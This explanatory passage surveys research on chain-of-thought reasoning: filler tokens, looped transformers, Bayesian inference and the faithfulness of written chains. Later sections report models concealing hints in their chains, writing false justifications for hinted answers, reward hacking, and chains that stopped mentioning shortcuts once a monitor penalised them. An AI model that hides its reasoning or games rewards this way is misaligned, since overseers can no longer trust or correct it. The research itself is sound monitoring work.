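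The experiment used a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the question is whether the list contains three strings whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 in every column. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on a mixture of dots and written solutions. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it answered every test question correctly with only dots between the question and the answer. Networks trained to answer immediately reached 66%, which is close to chance, even with five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six strings, the network could learn the task with or without dots.

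Dots work here because 3SUM splits into independent parts. At each dot, the network can add a different pair of strings in one layer, then use the next layer to search for a third string that completes the sum. At the answer position, it only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

The cup problem does not split up in this way. The dots are the same whatever the network computes, so they could all go through the network in a single pass. To compute the ball's position after swap 50 at one of the dots, the network needs results about the earlier swaps from a lower layer, and adding dots adds positions but no layers. In circuit terms, a transformer with polynomially many dots stays inside TC⁰. A written "4", by contrast, depends on what the network has just computed and carries that result back to the bottom layer.

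The network also had difficulty learning to use dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. They also trained it on written solutions in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as steps in human solutions usually do, but in eight of nine runs it still did not learn to use the dots. Earlier tests on commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had found no benefit from dots either.

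Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve short systems of equations, for example to find 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. Dots or similar filler, such as counting "1 2 3 4 5", raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numerical facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

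Brauer and colleagues could also decode intermediate results, such as the value of y, from the networks' hidden activations at the dots. In another task, the models had to recall a fact and add a number to it. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the activations at 100 dots with those from a question about a different fact, the model gave the other question's answer in 13% of cases, so the dots do affect the answer.

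The gain is consistent with the limit on dots. The equations have to be solved in order, but they take only a few steps, which fit within the layers of a large network. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate results appeared at the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote out its working, each result instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to give the network more room for the computation it would otherwise do in a single pass.

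### Repeating computation inside the network

A model can also take more sequential steps without writing anything, if its designers let results return directly to lower layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers two ways of doing this. One, called Coconut, uses the network's final hidden activations as the next input, called a continuous latent thought, instead of picking a token at each step. These activations are a list of several thousand numbers, which can carry far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits.

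The other way is to run the same group of layers several times before choosing a token. Researchers call this technique recurrent depth and the network a looped transformer. A looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that an ordinary transformer can perform with a chain of thought, using no more loops than the chain has tokens, and sometimes far fewer. For example, it could track the ball through a thousand swaps in about ten loops by repeatedly combining swaps in pairs, while the written chain takes a thousand tokens.

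Nobody can read these steps because they leave no text. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. The technique applies to only part of the network, according to Kahn's (2026) *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues responded that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

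Pachocki also expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to such changes in design. Late in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text. A better model may track the ball through more swaps in a single pass, but if its number of layers and loops is fixed, the theorems still imply that some lists of swaps are too long for it.

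## Is sampling a chain of thought a form of probabilistic inference?

Probabilistic inference computes how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and it is the standard method for reasoning from uncertain premises. Language models seem closer to this than to deduction because they assign probabilities to tokens and sample from them. The resemblance may be superficial, depending on what those probabilities represent.

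### Bayes' rule and a medical test

Suppose 1% of a population has a disease. A test comes out positive for 90% of the people who have it and for 9% of those who do not. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

| Out of 10,000 people | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 891 | 9,009 | 9,900 |
| Total | 981 | 9,019 | 10,000 |

Of the 981 people who test positive, 90 (about 9%) are ill. Most positive results come from healthy people because healthy people far outnumber ill people.

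Dividing the four inner numbers by 10,000 gives the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of health and test result. The evidence, a positive result, rules out the "Negative" column. What remains has to be rescaled so that it adds up to 1. Bayes' rule does both steps in one formula:

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

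The 1% is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and the 9% is the posterior, the probability after it. If the person takes a second test whose errors are independent of the first test's, the 9% becomes the new prior, and a second positive result raises the probability to about 50%.

### What exact inference guarantees

Exact inference offers a guarantee similar to soundness, because the posterior follows from the joint distribution and the evidence. But if the joint distribution is wrong, the posterior can be wrong too. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the true posterior after one positive test is 53%, but a program that still assumes 1% will compute 9%, even if it makes no calculation errors.

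Someone who bets using probabilities that break the rules can also lose money. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of someone who assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to another when exactly one of them will happen. This person should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the first outcome occurs, and 0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. The two tickets cost 1.10 and together always pay 1, a guaranteed loss of 0.10 that philosophers call a Dutch book.

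The table above has four cells, but a table for 100 yes-or-no variables would have about 10³⁰. A Bayesian network saves space by recording only how each variable depends on a few others, which often, but not always, makes exact inference feasible. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability. A network can represent a logical formula in which a coin flip decides whether each statement is true. The probability that the formula is true is then above zero exactly when some combination of truth values satisfies it, so a program that could always compute this probability could also solve satisfiability.

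When exact inference takes too long, programs often use Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability from random samples. A program could simulate people, keep those who test positive, and count how many of them are ill. If the true proportion is p, the typical error of an estimate from n independent samples is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the medical test, this is about 2.9 percentage points with 100 positive cases and 0.29 with 10,000, so making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples. Only about one simulated person in ten tests positive, and with rarer evidence the program would have to discard almost everyone it simulated.

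### Probabilities of tokens and probabilities of events

When a language model answers the medical question, it might assign a probability of 0.98 to the token "9" in "about 9%". This 0.98 is the probability of a token, not the posterior probability that the patient is ill, which the answer gives as about 9%. If the question is simply whether the patient is ill, the model might assign 0.99 to "No" because "No" is the better guess, and this 0.99 is not the posterior either.

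The two kinds of probability can coincide. Suppose a model is trained on millions of medical records, each giving a test result followed by a diagnosis. After "positive", the best prediction assigns "ill" a probability of 0.09, which equals the posterior. But the model could have learned this number as a frequency in the records, without combining a base rate with error rates.

A program can sample from a posterior without computing any probability. For example, if 9% of the records with a positive test result are marked "ill", a program that picks one of those records at random and copies the diagnosis will write "ill" 9% of the time.

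### Summing over chains of thought

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, treat the chain of thought as a latent variable, meaning one that affects the result but is not itself of interest. If x is the question, c a chain of thought and a an answer, then

P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(a | x, c)

where the sum runs over every possible chain. An answer's probability is the total for all the chains that lead to it. Statisticians call this summing marginalization.

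Zhou explains the idea with a problem from GSM8K. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. Suppose a model writes chains with the following (invented) probabilities:

| Chain of thought | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13, and 13 × 2 = 26 | 0.30 | $26 |
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18 | 0.25 | $18 |
| 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18 | 0.20 | $18 |
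| 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18 | 0.15 | $18 |
| All others | 0.10 | Various |

The most likely single chain leaves out the baking and gives $26, even though the most likely answer is $18, with a total probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token each time, tends toward a single likely chain and could easily give $26. Zhou's lecture presents this as a mismatch between what decoding does and what people want from it.

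No program can add up the probabilities of all the chains, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ chains of 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues instead sample multiple responses and choose the most frequent answer, a method they call self-consistency. This is a Monte Carlo estimate of the most probable answer. With the numbers in the table, one sampled response is right 60% of the time, and the most frequent answer among 40 is right about 98% of the time.

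When each of 40 sampled responses per question had one vote, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. (Leading models now solve nearly all of these problems with a single chain.) When Wang and colleagues instead weighted each response by its probability, accuracy was only 59.9%. One reason is that probable chains already turn up more often in the sample, so weighting them counts their probability twice and lets a few short, likely chains decide the vote.

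Voting does not match the formula exactly. Wang and colleagues sampled from PaLM with a setting that makes probable tokens even more probable, so the votes estimate a sharpened version of the model's distribution. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Zhou asked the lecture audience whether voting would make sense for a model that answers without a chain. The formula implies that it would not, because there are no chains to sum over and a program can read the probability of a short answer directly from the model.

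### Why more samples do not make a wrong answer right

The vote estimates P(a | x), the model's distribution over answers. If the chains that omit the baking had a total probability of 0.60, a vote among 40 responses would usually choose $26, and a vote among 10,000 would almost always do so. Drawing more samples reduces the Monte Carlo error toward zero but does not correct the answer. The same limit applies when a system votes on each step of a long task.

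Zhou reports that answers that more samples agree on are more often correct. This is a useful finding about particular models and problems, but it does not follow from the formula. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM gave its responses similar length-adjusted probabilities, and concluded that PaLM could not distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions.

The share of votes for an answer also doesn't give the probability of an event. If 100 sampled chains all conclude that the patient with one positive test is probably healthy, the vote is unanimous, but the patient's probability of illness is still 9%.

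Sampling a chain of thought does not involve Bayes' rule. The network directly outputs P(c | x), the probability of a chain c given a question x, and only its training determines whether these probabilities change as they should with the evidence in the question.

### Linking facts that rarely appear together

Network depth is one reason intermediate tokens help. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, found another in the training data. They give the example of asking what the climate is like in France's capital. Encyclopedia articles about France name the capital, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but articles about France seldom describe Paris's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can link two statements that are each common in its training data.

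If A affects C only through B, the link has the same form as the sum over chains:

P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) × P(C | B)

Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, B equals A with probability 0.9, and C equals B with probability 0.9. If A is 1, the probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A learner whose data never include A and C together may have no better direct estimate than 0.5. If it has learned each link imperfectly, as 0.8 instead of 0.9, going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is closer to 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through the intermediate variables improves an idealized learner's estimates on chains of any length, if its data contain only pairs of neighboring variables.

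They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training text gave the values of only some variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. When the texts covered small groups of variables that strongly influenced each other, the models estimated the relationships between these pairs much better if they first wrote values for variables in between. The models did about as well when they chose these variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing values for irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate steps also helped little when the texts showed nearly all the variables, or when they grouped variables that were largely unrelated.

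Prystawski and colleagues averaged the results of ten sampled chains. The example with A, B and C shows why. A chain containing "B is 1" leads to a probability of 0.9 for C, and one containing "B is 0" leads to 0.1, so only averaging over many chains gives 0.82. One chain is enough for the question about France because nearly all the probability lies on Paris.

### Testing whether predictions cohere

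Someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot learn about the world from data they have made up. Suppose a coin may have any bias, with all biases equally likely at first. After one flip that lands heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next will be heads. Now imagine that next flip. If it is heads, the prediction for the flip after it rises to 3/4, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 1/2. On average, it stays where it was:

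2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

A model has the martingale property if its predictions stay the same on average after it conditions on data it generated itself. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses this property to test language models. It describes a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to generate the other 50. If the generated results shift the model's predictions on average, the company is treating invented data as evidence.

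Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the list. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over the next 25 flips, but left it more often over 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) objects that such tasks obscure the model's actual predictive distribution. The tested models are also old, and they predicted each result without a chain of thought.

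He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the test to chains of thought themselves. A Bayesian's current belief already takes into account whatever further thought might turn up, so it should not predict the direction in which the belief will move. A second language model read each chain and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted the line

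change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀

β₁ would be zero for a Bayesian. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, so the chains tended to reinforce the initial opinion. β₁ averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on opinions from a Reddit debating forum.

A positive slope could also mean that the first opinions were too cautious and the chains corrected them. But on forecasting questions, predictions were less accurate for the combinations with steeper slopes, which counts against this explanation. He and colleagues included one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, whose slopes were all positive, but did not study such models systematically.

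### Training models to update their predictions

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn to update as a Bayesian would. In each of five rounds, a simulated customer chose one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model had to infer the customer's preferences from these choices and predict the next one. There were only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly.

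| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Eight models without special training | 36–45% | 37–58% |
| Three models trained on the customers' actual choices | 43–50% | 53–62% |
| Three models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 55–57% | 68–76% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Asking the untrained models for a chain of thought did not help much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often relied on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

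Training models on the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training them on the right answers, even though the guesses were often wrong. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because they thought the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain while evidence was scarce. The benefit carried over to choosing hotels, where the models trained on guesses reached 59–66% accuracy, up from 36–41% before training.

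The trained models did better than the exact program when real people replaced the simulated customers. The program's calculations were exact, but its joint distribution was wrong because it assumed that people would always choose according to their stated preferences, and they sometimes didn't.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) partly decoded the prior and posterior over the customer's preferences from the hidden activations in these models' middle layers. The decoding was more accurate in the model trained on the Bayesian guesses than in the one trained on actual choices. Altering the activations to insert a different prior somewhat changed the first model's recommendations. The models recommended a flight without writing a chain of thought, so any Bayesian updating took place in the hidden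 activations.

### What current models do

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on invented proteins. The prompt gave prior probabilities for eight classes of protein, the probabilities of various measurements for each class, and the results so far. The model had to state the posterior. Without a chain of thought, all five models tested gave poor posteriors, and by the last measurement they assigned the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact program did. Three of the models, versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, could also write a chain of thought first. When they did, they set up Bayes' rule correctly and came very close to the exact posterior, with occasional arithmetic errors.

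A harder version had no exact formula and called for a Monte Carlo simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this in its chain of thought, but it could not run one and made up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference program.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no serious errors when the cases had at most one feature. They made such errors when there were more features, mainly in the estimated probabilities. Some of these errors may reflect a different reading of the data, since they shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers against another rule for how the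 features affect the outcome.

A model's probabilities can still conflict from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked for forecasts of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90% or at least 95% on a review site. The second event cannot be more probable than the first. When each question had its own conversation, most models broke rules of this kind in more than half of the cases. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one of 30. The earlier answers were then part of the input, so the model could keep later ones consistent with them.

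The inconsistencies may often be small. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' probabilities are seldom exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments usually make them so. But in the strategic games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated in a roughly Bayesian way at first and got worse as the interaction went on.

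### Which parts of the analogy hold

In the medical test example, a person could sample 100 chains from a model, each ending in "ill" or "healthy", and count the answers. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of chains. But it estimates how often the model would write "ill", which equals the probability of illness only if training has made the two match.

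Alternatively, the model could write out Bayes' rule in a single chain and arrive at 9%. The inference is then in the content of the text, and sampling is how the model produces that text. A correct calculation gives the right posterior for the stated numbers, but sampling doesn't ensure that the model will write a correct one. If the model writes a program instead, the computer does the arithmetic reliably, and the main remaining risk is that the program describes the wrong problem.

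## Does the written chain describe how the answer was computed?

A model can write out a correct calculation and still have reached its answer in some other way. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Its validity depends only on whether each written step follows from its premises.

If a network uses a shortcut to answer that Pim is a tarp and then writes a valid derivation, the chain proves the answer but misreports how the network computed it. Another network might treat the rule "every lom is a tarp" as "every tarp is a lom", conclude from it that Pim is a tarp, and write exactly that. Its chain describes the computation accurately, though the argument is invalid. A proof checker can establish from the text alone whether a chain is valid, but not whether it is faithful to the computation, because two networks can write the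 same text after different computations.

A chain may leave out something that influenced the answer, or give a reason that had no influence on it. It may also be post-hoc, which *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) defines as reasoning that the model generates after the conclusion is already determined. The chain comes before the answer on the page, but the network may have computed "Yes" before generating the first word. Lanham et al. note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For instance, a network might apply both rules internally and then write them down.

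### Hints that go unmentioned

Nobody knows the full computation behind a model's answer, so researchers cannot compare the chain with it directly. They can instead add an influence of their own and see whether the chain mentions it. Using this method, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that text suggesting a particular answer changed what models answered, while the chains did not mention that text. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models.

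The test has four steps:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say D.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint has probably changed its answer.
4. The researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

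The score is the share of changed answers whose chains mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint gave the answer along with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to be brief.

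The researchers then tried to make Claude mention hints more often by rewarding it for right answers to difficult mathematics and programming problems. They reasoned that a model that needs its chain to solve hard problems might put more of its real computation into the chain. The rate of mentioning hints rose by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, then leveled off at 28% and 20%.

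In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the question asks what increases the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint. The explanation gives the reader a false reason for the model's choice, which is worse than only omitting the real one.

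The questions were multiple-choice, and the models could often answer them without a chain of thought. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the text may have to include the steps it actually uses.

### The same question asked both ways

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing is bigger, later or further south than another, then asked the reverse in a separate conversation.

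One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" in 198 of 200 responses. In one of them, its stated reason was that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of a place in the southern hemisphere, which is correct. By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model answered "No" in 126 of 200 responses, and in one its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain sounds reasonable on its own, but no single rule could have produced both answers.

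Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question from each model. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean toward "Yes" or "No" across all questions of the same type. And it had to do worse on the version whose correct answer went against that leaning.

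| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The reasoning models' much better rates here are not comparable with their rates in the hint experiment. The hint experiment's rates cover only the answers that a hint changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, including the many that a model answered consistently. The 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (two pairs) is how often one symptom of unfaithfulness appeared, and chains without that symptom could still be unfaithful.

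Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models have a bias toward "Yes" or "No" on some types of question and write an argument to fit. They acknowledge that the order of the names might instead affect which facts a model recalls, in which case the chain might accurately report the facts that led to the answer. But they also found evidence against this explanation: probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's hidden activations, could partly detect the bias before the chain began.

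When Arcuschin and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer chains, of up to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful chains rose slightly. The model now made up reasons for answering "Yes" or "No" to some questions that it had declined to answer under the shorter limit for lack of information.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also study the computation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the sum while a parallel path computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

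That explanation describes a valid way to add, but this model added differently. The model wrote the explanation after the answer, so it could not have contributed to the 95. If the model had written the same carrying steps before the answer, as in a chain of thought, they might have been part of the computation.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, adds numbers when it writes the steps first. For example, it adds 111 and 435 by writing 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. When the researchers changed a digit in a written step, the next number changed to match in only 39.3% of cases on average. Even when the model only had to copy the changed final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time. The model could evidently get the answer another way, which is plausible for sums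 this easy.

The altered digit may itself have caused the network to switch to that route. To test this, Kang and colleagues made the change in the hidden activations, one layer at a time, instead of in the text. At the second addition, the model's result usually matched the altered number when the change was in layers 5 to 19, but usually not when it was in earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers check the written steps for errors, and that a change made after this check goes undetected. If so, the network may rely on unaltered written steps more than the 39.3% figure indicates.

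Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Physics of Language Models* that a small model planned its solutions to school mathematics problems without writing the plan down. They trained the model from scratch on artificial word problems. A very simple one might state that X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X and Y is X + 2, and ask for Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, and skips E. The model almost always wrote the shortest solution, even when a problem needed more steps than any in its training data.

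To skip E, the model has to determine which quantities the answer depends on. Ye and colleagues placed a probe at the end of the question, before the first written step. On ordinary test problems, the probe predicted whether a given quantity was needed with an accuracy of about 95% or more. The model had also computed the dependencies between quantities that were irrelevant to the question, although its training never required this.

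A probe can show that the activations contain information, but the network may not use it. Here the model's mistakes suggest that it did use the information. When a problem asked an unfamiliar kind of question, the model sometimes computed quantities it did not need, and in most of these cases the probe had already classified them as necessary. The written solutions are incomplete rather than false, because they show what the model calculated but not how it chose what to calculate.

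### Training that changes what the chain mentions

Developers can unintentionally make chains less faithful. Models in training sometimes reward hack, meaning they earn a reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's chain of thought.

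Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results: the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the chains, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone monitoring only the chains would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the chain, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

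After this training, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. A chain's faithfulness therefore depends partly on what developers reward, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have unusually strong control over what its chain of thought contains. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

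### Whether a faithful chain has to name the hint

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test treats every omission as unfaithfulness. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of activations, so a short text has to leave most of it out. A chain that omits the hint may still accurately describe other parts of the computation.

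They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains failed it for every type of hint. They then applied other tests to the failed chains, including one that replaces the chain with three dots to see whether the answer changes. By that test, more than 20% of the failed chains had affected the answer in many settings, and up to 72% had in one test of a larger model.

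Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated how often at least one chain in a group of k would mention the hint. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, and the hint about a professor, this was close to 90% for groups of 16. They take the rise with k as a sign that the silent chains were merely incomplete. This is weak evidence. If a model mentioned the hint at random in one response out of eight, at least one of 16 responses would mention it with probability

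1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88

The other responses could still be misleading. With two subtler types of hint, extra samples hardly helped the small models at all.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question without the hint and c the chain the model writes for it. Let xₕ be the question with the hint and cₕ the chain it writes then. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a chain, then

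direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.30. Leaving out the hint but using the chain the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so more of the hint's influence passes through the chain.

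With the hint about a professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when a label in the prompt gave the answer, which is consistent with the model copying the answer and then justifying it. The indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right options in the examples. For Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model, the chains instead made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was a label.

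These results refute the idea that such chains never affect the answer. But a text can influence an answer without describing where the answer came from. Suppose a hint leads a model to write an argument that fish causes cancer. That argument might well make the model more likely to answer "fish" even if the hint were removed from the prompt, but a reader would not learn from it that the hint had led the model to write it. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out the hint does not prove a chain unfaithful, and their evidence supports that claim.

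The program used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The findings of two other tests held when the tests were repeated on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

### Whether the reasoning is in the hidden states

If the text is often an incomplete or misleading report, the reasoning may take place mainly in the hidden states, as Wang argues. Unfaithful chains count against the view that the content of the text produces the answer, but they are not direct evidence for hidden reasoning. Wang relies on two other kinds of study for that evidence.

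In some studies, researchers could tell from a reasoning model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model had fully written it out, and could then cut the chain short with little or no loss of accuracy. In others, researchers adjusted a small number of features in the hidden states and improved accuracy without asking for a chain of thought, and in larger models the gain was close to that from writing one.

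Wang gives less weight to the first kind, because information that a probe can read may play no part in producing the answer. Many studies of the second kind did not control for the amount of computation. Wang would consider the thesis overturned if studies repeatedly found that, with computation held fixed, changing the content of written steps affects answers more than comparable changes to hidden states do. Wang would also consider it overturned if extra computation alone accounted for the gains.

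The first comparison is hard to make fairly because a written token can affect later tokens only through the hidden activations computed from it. Altering those activations will therefore often change the answer even when their content came from the text. Whether the network needs the written steps also depends on the length of the problem. A network can add two three-digit numbers in one pass, so the written steps may be optional, but it cannot track a ball through an arbitrarily long list of swaps in one pass, so at some length it has to get earlier results from the text. Wang accepts that the text can be an essential part of the reasoning on tasks that require explicit intermediate steps. The evidence for hidden reasoning is therefore strongest on problems that a network could solve without a chain, and most faithfulness experiments have used such problems.

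### How well people report their own reasoning

A chain that misdescribes a model's computation does not by itself show that the model was not reasoning, because people also misdescribe how they reach their answers. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence of this. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

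Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older study by Norman Maier, much like the hint experiment. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Many soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third reported that the swinging cord had given them the idea. One of the others, a psychology professor, recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

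Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind such judgments and explain them by citing plausible causes. Yet the people in Maier's study had solved the problem, and few would deny that they reasoned. So a false report of how someone reached an answer does not show that no reasoning took place.

This leaves open whether models reason. Psychologists have grounds other than self-reports for thinking that people reason, and the case that models reason also needs other grounds. The human reports also came after the fact, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. A closer human parallel to a chain of thought is long division on paper, where the written figures are part of the calculation and a wrong figure usually makes the answer wrong.

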